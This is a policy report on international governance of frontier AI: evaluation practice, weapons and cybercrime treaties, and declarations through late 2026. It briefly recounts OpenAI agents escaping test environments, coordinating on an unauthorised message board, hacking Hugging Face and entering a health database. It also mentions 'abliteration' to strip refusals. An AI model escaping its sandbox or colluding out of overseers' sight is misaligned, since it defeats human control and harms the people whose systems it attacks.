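When testers took away the tool for running Python programs, the models usually found another way to run them, but on InterCode one model then used 13 times as many tokens as before and the other used 120 times as many. Faults in the test environment affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed, and might have made the models look weaker than they were. Testers should check that every task can be solved with the tools provided.

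**Scoring.** On InterCode, one model solved 49% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others. For the other model, the figure was 57%. So a tester who counts a task as solved after one success in ten attempts will report a much higher score than one who averages the attempts. The first method better reflects the danger from a criminal who can try again unnoticed. If a model does the grading, people should check a sample of its grades in every language.

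Testers should report a range as well as a score. In the third exercise, the range narrowed little after five attempts per task, probably because the number of tasks limited its precision. More attempts help most when there is only one long task, such as a simulated network, but they don't show how the model would do on a different network.

Most companies' policies provide for tests before release, and many also provide for tests during training and after release. OpenAI's highest threshold requires safeguards while a model is still in development, so a test just before release would come too late for that threshold. Bello points out that companies may use their most capable models internally without outsiders knowing that they exist. A standard that applied only at release would miss those models, and thieves could steal their weights in the meantime. For an open-weight model, tests are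 useful only before the weights are published.

### Secret tasks and closed models

A government can't publish every task it uses to test models, because good questions about biological weapons could help an attacker, and the correct answers certainly could. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute asks testers to publish enough for others to understand and trust their results. It allows "selective disclosure", in which testers explain their purpose and methods but withhold hazardous data and ways to get around safeguards.

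If a government kept its test tasks secret, other governments would have to trust a score on questions they couldn't see. To reduce this problem, each government could write its own secret tasks to a common specification, and all of them could also run a harmless public set. If their results matched on the public set but not on the secret ones, they would know to look for differences between the tasks. Close partners can also share secret tasks, as France did when it let Britain run its unpublished hacking tasks in the second exercise. Rivals would be much less likely to do that.

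Secrecy also helps keep tasks out of training data, and NAAIMES suggests keeping the questions or the answers private for that reason. But testers who send secret questions to a developer's servers reveal them to the developer. They would need either a binding promise that the developer won't keep the questions or a copy of the model on their own machines. They could also replace tasks regularly and carry a few over from one version to the next to keep scores comparable, as exam boards do.

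Access to the models is harder to secure. The network mostly avoided the problem by testing open-weight models, but it can't test a closed model properly without the developer's cooperation. By September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies had called for independent evaluators to work inside frontier developers. In response, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from more than 100 researchers and others, called for several evaluation organisations at each company, with full editorial control over their findings. It also said that no AI company should own these organisations or make payment depend on what they find. These conditions would make the findings more credible, but only a law or an enforceable contract could make a company give evaluators access and maintain it after a bad result.

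Much of the expertise on weapons belongs to national security agencies. A biologist at a public institute may not know which details a weapons programme would find useful, and those who do know often can't say, which limits what governments can share even when they want to cooperate. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which promises a common framework for evaluation, commits its signatories to publishing only their "non-sensitive" findings. Agencies could share a result, such as whether a model is above or below the threshold, without revealing the test questions. That might satisfy an ally, but a rival would probably want evidence. Hacking tests are again easier to share, because a simulated company network needn't contain state secrets.

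Many governments also lack the means to run the tests. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada is wealthy, so a lack of money doesn't fully explain this, and either country may have preferred other work. Automatic grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and there was no Indian institute to check the Telugu and Hindi grading. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and lead part of the test. Without this, a country that helps to write a standard may still have to rely on another government's results.

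## Do existing weapons and cybercrime treaties cover AI?

A common test would show governments what a model can do but wouldn't oblige anyone to act on the result. Governments already have binding duties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and computer crime, most of which are older than any frontier model. These duties apply to a weapon or a break-in whether or not AI was involved. They put almost no limits on the model itself, and no comparable treaty covers disinformation.

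### Chemical weapons

The 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, promise never to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and never to help anyone else do so. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals based on their intended use. Under the OPCW's definition, any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for one, is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection, and has a type and amount that fit that use. Chlorine is lawful for treating water but is a chemical weapon when put in a bomb. The ban therefore covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, including any that AI might design. The nerve agent that attackers used to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 was not on any of the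 convention's lists, but using it still broke the treaty.

The definition also covers munitions and equipment specifically designed for using them. A general-purpose AI model is neither, so a state can own, sell or publish one freely. But a government that used a model to design a nerve agent for its army would break the treaty, because it would be developing a chemical weapon. Each party must also make the banned activities crimes for people and companies on its territory, so a company that knowingly adapted a model for a poisoner would be liable. A company would probably not be liable for publishing a model that a stranger later misused, because it would not have known of the plan.

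The convention bases its inspections on three lists, called schedules, which sort the chemicals of most concern by their danger and civilian uses. Parties declare the plants that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit them. NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a guide from the Indian authority for the treaty, explains that any party can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another party's territory. No party did so in the convention's first 25 years. Inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last declared stockpile was gone, but Syria, which joined in 2013, had kept part of its programme hidden.

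AI could weaken this system by helping people avoid the chemicals and purchases that inspectors watch. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by its scientific advisers, discusses software that plans how to make a chemical, and cloud laboratories, where customers run experiments on automated equipment over the internet. It cites a count of 15 organisations that run such laboratories. A customer who used both might make a complex molecule without handling any ingredients or equipment, and purchase records would show only part of the activity.

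OPCW (2024) announced that the organisation's Executive Council would discuss emerging technologies at every future session. A group of 15 experts from 14 countries worked on AI throughout 2025. The European Union and the United States funded the work, and China hosted a meeting in Shanghai. The group's report, published in March 2026, made 16 recommendations. For example, it recommended that the OPCW follow the development of automated laboratories, list signs of misuse, use AI to find inconsistencies in parties' declarations, and look for new ways to make known agents from unlisted chemicals. It also recommended that the OPCW keep a list of companies that offer chemical-design software, paying special attention to those that don't check who their users are. The list would cover tools like the one that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in 2022.

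None of the recommendations would restrict a model. The advisers discussed identity checks, filters and tests before release, but recommended only that the OPCW raise awareness among the companies and encourage good practice. Governments have not asked for more. *Statement of the European Union* (Attas, 2026) welcomed the findings and offered further funding. In September, China hosted a workshop in Hangzhou with participants from 31 countries, where a Chinese vice minister offered to help develop AI tools that support the chemical weapons ban, according to Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). So the United States, the EU and China are all willing to work on AI within the OPCW, at least while the work consists of studies and tools.

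### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has 189 parties, according to The Washington Times (2025). Its ban also depends on purpose, so parties may not develop or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, whatever their origin or method of production. A virus designed with AI and made as a weapon would be illegal, but the AI model used to design it would again fall outside the ban.

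The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Parties are supposed to exchange information each year about their laboratories and vaccine plants, and many don't. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for almost two decades.

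Inspections for biological weapons would be harder than for chemical ones. A laboratory can grow a large stock of germs from a tiny sample and destroy it quickly, so inspectors can't detect violations by checking for missing material. Lewis notes that negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries, because the same equipment can produce biological weapons. He also cites the 1998 US bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which was based partly on soil samples taken nearby. He uses it as a biological example, although the United States suspected the plant of making an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. The case still shows how badly a government can go wrong when it has to judge a dual-use plant from outside.

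Governments spent seven years negotiating a system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), until the Bush administration rejected the draft in 2001, as Responsible Statecraft recounts. In 2022 they agreed to try again and set up a working group that decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie, describes the group's August session in Geneva. The chair opened with recent news that researchers had used AI to design new viruses. Delegates spent much of the first day reopening wording they had already accepted informally. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft at earlier sessions, and the United States now questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

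By the end of the week, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text, some of it only informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the agreed parts bind nobody unless the group adopts the whole report, and only five working days remained, from 7 to 11 December. An Italian ambassador who had helped to start the process warned that it could collapse without a deal, leaving governments back where they were in 2021.

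The draft would set up one body to review scientific developments, which could include AI, and another to promote cooperation. On verification, it mostly lists topics for governments to discuss next, and agreeing to it would not start inspections.

President Trump raised expectations in September 2025 when he told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged governments to use the political opening instead of analysing the details. Few details were available, and The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* points out that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan with the speech. AI might help to compare declarations and spot oddities, but it can't create a verification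 system that the parties haven't agreed to, as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues.

### Weapons in the hands of individuals and groups

Both conventions were written mainly for states. The Security Council addressed criminals and terrorists more directly in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including those that have not joined the conventions. Under the resolution, states may not support anyone outside government who tries to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must criminalize such attempts, as well as helping or financing them. They must also secure "related materials" at home and control their export.

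The resolution defines related materials to include technology that could be used to design such weapons, if a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers it. None of the weapons treaties' lists includes general-purpose models. But if a state put the weights of certain models on its own control list because they could help to design weapons, the resolution would arguably require that state to guard them and control their export. Governments could therefore bring some models under an existing worldwide duty without negotiating a new treaty. Each government would still decide what to list, so a model controlled in one country might be available to download from another.

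Enforcement is weak. A Security Council committee collects reports from states and arranges help for those that ask, but it can't inspect or punish anyone. Many poorer states have passed only some of the laws the resolution requires. The resolution also doesn't mention hacking or disinformation.

### Hacking

The main treaty on computer crime is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, with about 80 parties, including the United States and Japan. It requires them to outlaw acts such as breaking into computers and damaging data, and to help one another collect evidence and extradite suspects. Using an AI agent to break into a computer is the same crime as typing the commands oneself. The treaty relies on police and courts, so it has no inspections.

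One article also requires parties to punish people who make or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for these crimes, if they intend someone to use it that way. The article exempts authorised testing and protection. It could cover WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller advertised to criminals in 2023. It wouldn't cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far better at hacking, because Moonshot built it for general use.

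China and Russia never joined the Budapest Convention, and Russia pressed for a UN treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Both countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, along with the EU and dozens of other states, but the United States did not. At the end of 2025, the treaty was far short of the 40 ratifications it needed to take effect. Its list of hacking offences closely follows the Budapest Convention's, including the article on hacking tools. Human rights groups object that it also obliges governments to share electronic evidence about any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, which in some countries includes criticism of the government. A treaty with more members could help police reach suspects in more places, but neither convention limits what developers may release or stops governments from spying on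 one another.

#### The 2013 control on intrusion software

Governments have tried once to control hacking tools themselves. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that keeps shared export-control lists, added systems for creating, delivering and controlling "intrusion software" to those lists, along with the technical knowledge needed to develop it. Intrusion software evades a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands. The members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

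Defenders need the same knowledge. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to show the software's maker, who may be in another country, exactly how an attack would work. When the US government published a draft rule in 2015, security companies complained that they would need licences to report flaws abroad, or even to discuss them with their own foreign offices. That year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for revealing flaws, because it found the export rules too complicated. The United States set its draft aside and returned to negotiations with the other members. In 2017 they exempted knowledge shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

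The narrowed control doesn't cover frontier models. It applies to software "specially designed" for intrusion, and Wassenaar's general rules exempt software that is already public, which includes published weights. A new entry based on a model's hacking ability would repeat the original mistake, because that ability is dual-use too. The 2017 solution would be hard to copy because it exempts people based on why they share something, and a developer that publishes weights can't know why anyone downloads them.

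### Disinformation

The closest thing to a disinformation treaty is a 1936 League of Nations convention on radio. It banned broadcasts that would harm international understanding through statements the broadcaster knew, or should have known, were false. Nazi Germany and the United States never joined. Britain, France, Australia and the Netherlands left in the 1980s, and hardly anyone uses it now.

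Free-speech law makes a modern version difficult. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most states have joined, protects the right to receive and pass on information "regardless of frontiers". Governments may restrict this right only by law and where necessary for certain aims, such as protecting national security or other people's reputations. American law limits the government even more. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign communist propaganda by post. In 2012 it struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals, because a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely by being false. The US government can't avoid these constitutional limits by signing a treaty.

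Governments also disagree about what information is harmful. In 2011 China, Russia and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct at the UN under which countries would cooperate against information that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability. Western governments thought it would permit censorship. Since 2022 Russians have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about their army, which in practice has included reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine.

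An agreement against fake accounts might avoid some of this, because it would concern who is speaking, not whether the message is true. It would also fit researchers' finding that AI can persuade people well without deliberate lies. But governments use fake accounts too. In 2020 and 2021, the US military ran some to discredit China's COVID-19 vaccine in the Philippines. A ban would probably be least effective against governments, the operators that matter most.

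### How far the nuclear comparison works

People who want stronger rules for AI often point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return for states forgoing nuclear weapons, the treaty lets them use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from others, and commits the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many other members think the five have not kept that commitment.

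The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras to make sure none has gone missing. If some has, the agency's board can report the state to the Security Council. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says that states accept these intrusive inspections because they strongly believe nuclear war would be intolerable. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within about a decade. Only nine have it today, though this is probably due in part to American promises to defend allies.

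A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Belfield argues that chips are even easier to control, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between six and 59 manufacturers. This is a good argument for the next frontier model but a weaker one for models that already exist, because the computation needed to match a given model has been falling about sixfold a year. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which the IAEA puts at roughly 8 kilograms, stays about the same. If it fell as fast, 37 grams would be enough after three years. Belfield accepts that large improvements in algorithms would weaken his case.

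Anyone who has a model's weights can make a thousand copies in an afternoon, whereas a state that gives away uranium has less of it, and the recipient can't multiply it. Copying also matters for disarmament, because no inspector could establish that a government had deleted every copy of a model. After South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, inspectors could check its account by measuring its uranium and going through production records.

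Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, but inspectors can measure how enriched a sample is. Nobody can separate civilian from harmful capabilities in a general-purpose AI model in this way, because the same weights that help a hospital secure its network also help an intruder break into it. Far more people and businesses depend on these models than have ever handled enriched uranium, so a treaty that restricted AI to a few licensed users would deprive its members of much more civilian benefit than the nuclear treaty does.

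**Detectability.** Frontier training runs, like enrichment plants, need large buildings and a lot of electricity. In 2024 Belfield expected the biggest run possible in 2030 to use about 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. Satellite images can reveal a site of that size, but not whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Nuclear inspectors have had similar trouble. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections of its declared sites while it secretly tried to enrich uranium elsewhere. The IAEA learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. It then obtained wider rights of access from states willing to grant them, and began swabbing surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium, which can persist for years after the work has stopped. A finished model leaves no such traces, and running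 one may take only a few rented chips.

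## What have countries agreed about frontier AI?

By December 2026 no treaty limited which frontier models a company could train or publish. Governments had signed several declarations about the dangers of AI, the United States and China had agreed to talk, and some companies had promised to test their models and withhold the most dangerous ones. The promises most directly about proliferation came from companies or from officials speaking to journalists.

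### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and they were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They promised to study these risks together, but each country remained free to choose its own policies. They said developers had a particular responsibility to test their models, but did not specify any tests.

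On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. This agreement was voluntary, and Britain's testing institute works on that basis. The summit also led to the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

Companies made more specific promises at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to assess its models for severe risks before release and to publish the thresholds at which it would consider those risks intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds, which presumably rules out publishing the model's weights. The companies also promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers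 and their own staff.

A company that breaks these commitments faces no penalty beyond bad publicity. Some signatories were slow to publish their thresholds. METR's December 2025 comparison covered the policies of only twelve companies. None of them was Chinese, although Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had signed in Seoul.

Governments came closest to agreeing on shared thresholds at the same summit. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed that a model would pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help people outside government to make or use chemical or biological weapons. They planned to work out proposals for thresholds before the next summit. China attended the summit but didn't sign the agreement.

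Governments never agreed on the shared thresholds. The closing statement of France's AI Action Summit, held in February 2025, was mostly about access to AI, jobs and the environment. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill a growing industry, while the British government said the statement did too little on national security.

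India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 attracted more support. Almost 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It was easy to endorse because it was entirely voluntary and mainly concerned the benefits of AI and how to share them. Several companies also promised to publish data about how people use their models and to test the models in more languages, but no participant promised to restrict a dangerous model.

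The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU have signed it. States that ratify it must assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They don't have to apply it to national security, and it has no rules about model weights or dangerous capabilities.

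### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and held no second round while Joe Biden was president. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes this to a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion moved to politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two governments also had different aims. China saw AI talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks.

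In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought the policy sensible, so they only had to negotiate when and where to announce it. A promise to restrict the release of models would be much harder to reach this way, because a government might lose money and influence if it were the only one to keep the promise.

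#### Beijing, May 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 revived the talks. On 14 May, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol. It would contain best practices for keeping criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This was the most direct statement about proliferation to come from the talks.

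The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers Boeing aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths, but contains nothing about the protocol or any other AI issue. Five days after Bessent's interview, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. In the remarks carried by Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he talked about promoting AI and improving its governance, but didn't mention a protocol or non-state actors.

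Bessent had also told CNBC that he doubted the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI. He expected the United States to write its practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". China has no obvious reason to accept rules on those terms.

#### Washington, September 2026

China and the United States put an agreement on AI in writing after Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

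The White House published matching commitments, except that it called AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication that isn't specific to AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought working groups could stop problems from escalating.

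An incident channel could help somewhat against proliferation. If criminals stole the weights of an American model, for example, the US government could warn China before the thieves used the model to attack Chinese banks. But the government would have to know about the theft and be willing to admit it to a rival. Neither text requires it to send a warning.

#### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the next round of talks to share methods for testing models and set up the direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

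Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. China's official account is Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's security risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The only new agreement the account reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship in general. It does not indicate whether the AI dialogue had met.

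American officials described a more substantial result. On 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to develop joint safety measures for AI (RIA Novosti, *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ*, 2026). Bessent told CNBC the same day that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in any military decision made with AI, and not to let AI take major military action by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

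Both governments wrote down a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in 2024, so the lack of a text this time is a reason to treat Bessent's account of the conversation with caution, though it may be accurate. Human control of military decisions has little to do with proliferation, because it concerns how armed forces use the models they already have. Bessent said the best defence against the Chinese models that hackers were using was for American companies to stay ahead.

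The table separates what the two governments wrote from what American officials said.

| Meeting | In a written text | Only in American officials' spoken remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing about AI in the White House's list of results | A protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Either side should be able to warn the other promptly |
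| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi's call for coordination and human control, and Trump's for cooperation | Joint safety measures, and human involvement in military decisions |

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The United Nations and the Call for Control

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by the NYU Center on International Cooperation. The debate followed an incident in July in which a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. During the UN meetings, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

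On 21 September, the day before that debate opened, the leaders of Norway and Finland and other signatories published an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It carried 22 names that day, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan had not signed, although the appeal remained open to others.

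The signatories made three requests:

1. They asked companies to develop transparent safety procedures, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
2. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
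3. They asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The request for an institution goes further than anything in the earlier summit texts. The institution would give governments an agreed point at which to act, which they lack now. But the signatories asked countries only to "explore" it, and didn't say what the thresholds should be or what states would have to do after the meeting. They also called for mandatory tests without saying who would require them. The countries that signed could require tests under their own laws, but most frontier developers are in the two largest countries that didn't sign.

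#### The Security Council

France held the Security Council's presidency that month and called a meeting of ministers on 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued that the Council should discuss the subject because AI makes dual-use knowledge about hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked governments for safeguards. Amodei wanted countries to work out how to verify what models can do, set common standards for testing, and agree not to let AI build biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

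The US government has opposed global regulation of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or constrain it with a new global structure. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he repeated his opposition in Shenzhen.

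China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also spoke against limits on who may have AI, but for a different reason. He said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, warned against forming cliques that force others to take sides, and urged countries to promote open-source models. China supports a larger role for the UN, but the freely available models it promotes are the hardest to keep from criminals. Asia Times reports that in July China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, which may well want models they can download and run themselves.

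The meeting was a briefing with no vote. The Council could in principle bind every UN member, as it did in 2004 with its resolution on weapons and non-state actors. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and their speeches make it hard to see what limit on the spread of models both would accept.

#### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

The UN General Assembly also created two permanent forums on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individual experts. They summarise research for governments but may not prescribe policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together once a year, and its first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both forums cover only non-military uses of AI.

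The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, but nearly every other country that voted was in favour. In September, as the General Assembly opened, the panel published a brief on how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board and attacked Hugging Face. Such briefs can give governments that have no testing institutes a common account of what happened. But the panel can't order a company to hand over evidence, and the global dialogue can't adopt binding rules.

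### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. The governments were those of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese company. Five of the nine governments had already joined the Call for Control.

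The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, especially those involving hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the text on Government.nl, developers also agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to let independent evaluators examine the models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives companies wide discretion to refuse. Developers promised to keep the ability to shut down any model within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for employees who want to report dangers.

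The declaration has one cautious passage on published weights, which a shutdown mechanism can't control. Developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration" (altering the weights so that the model stops refusing requests). They also acknowledge that it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight models. Mistral AI publishes open-weight models and Hugging Face hosts them, so both companies would probably have refused anything stronger.

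The governments and companies also agreed to promptly share information about serious incidents, and to explore whether they need a new mechanism for this. This overlaps with the channel between the United States and China, but neither of those countries signed in Paris. The companies' signatures are still useful, because OpenAI and Anthropic could tell the British or French government about an incident even if the US government didn't.

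### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six days after Kratsios spoke against global governance, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

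The accord is domestic, but it could have effects abroad because people around the world use these companies' models, and good internal controls might prevent a theft of model weights that would endanger other countries. It also includes Google and Meta, which didn't sign in Paris. But the accord doesn't let foreign governments ask to see an auditor's findings, and it doesn't apply to Moonshot, Z.ai or Mistral AI. The commitments are voluntary, so a company could withdraw.

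### Which texts limit the spread of models?

Governments have promised to talk, study, test or report, but none of their texts restricts the spread of models. In the Seoul commitments, companies did promise to hold back models they consider too dangerous. But these commitments are voluntary, apply only to the companies that signed, and let each company decide what is too dangerous.

| Text | Parties | Legal force | Testing duties | Limits on spread | Verification |
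|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Political | Developers should test; no set tests | None | None |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Voluntary | Assess severe risks before release | Hold back a model whose risks are intolerable; protect unreleased weights | Public reports by the companies |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Political | Plans for shared thresholds | None | None |
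| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signatories include the US, Britain and the EU | Binding on states that ratify it | Assess risks to rights, democracy and the rule of law | None | Reports by states |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the US or Britain | Political | None | None | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Almost 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Political | None | None | None |
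| US–China results, September 2026 | The US and China | Political | None | None | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | An appeal | Asks companies for mandatory tests before release | None | Asks UN members to explore an institution that could enable it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | US companies | Voluntary and domestic | Outside auditors | None on foreign developers | Auditors hired by the companies |
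| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies | Political and voluntary | A common framework; outside evaluators where appropriate | None; notes the risk of removed safeguards | No inspections |

Two model releases show the gaps in these agreements. Moonshot signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the Paris Declaration, so it did not violate either when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and published GLM-5.2 in June. Whether that release was consistent with the commitments depends on Z.ai's thresholds, and in its comparison the previous December, METR had found no policy from Z.ai that would set them.

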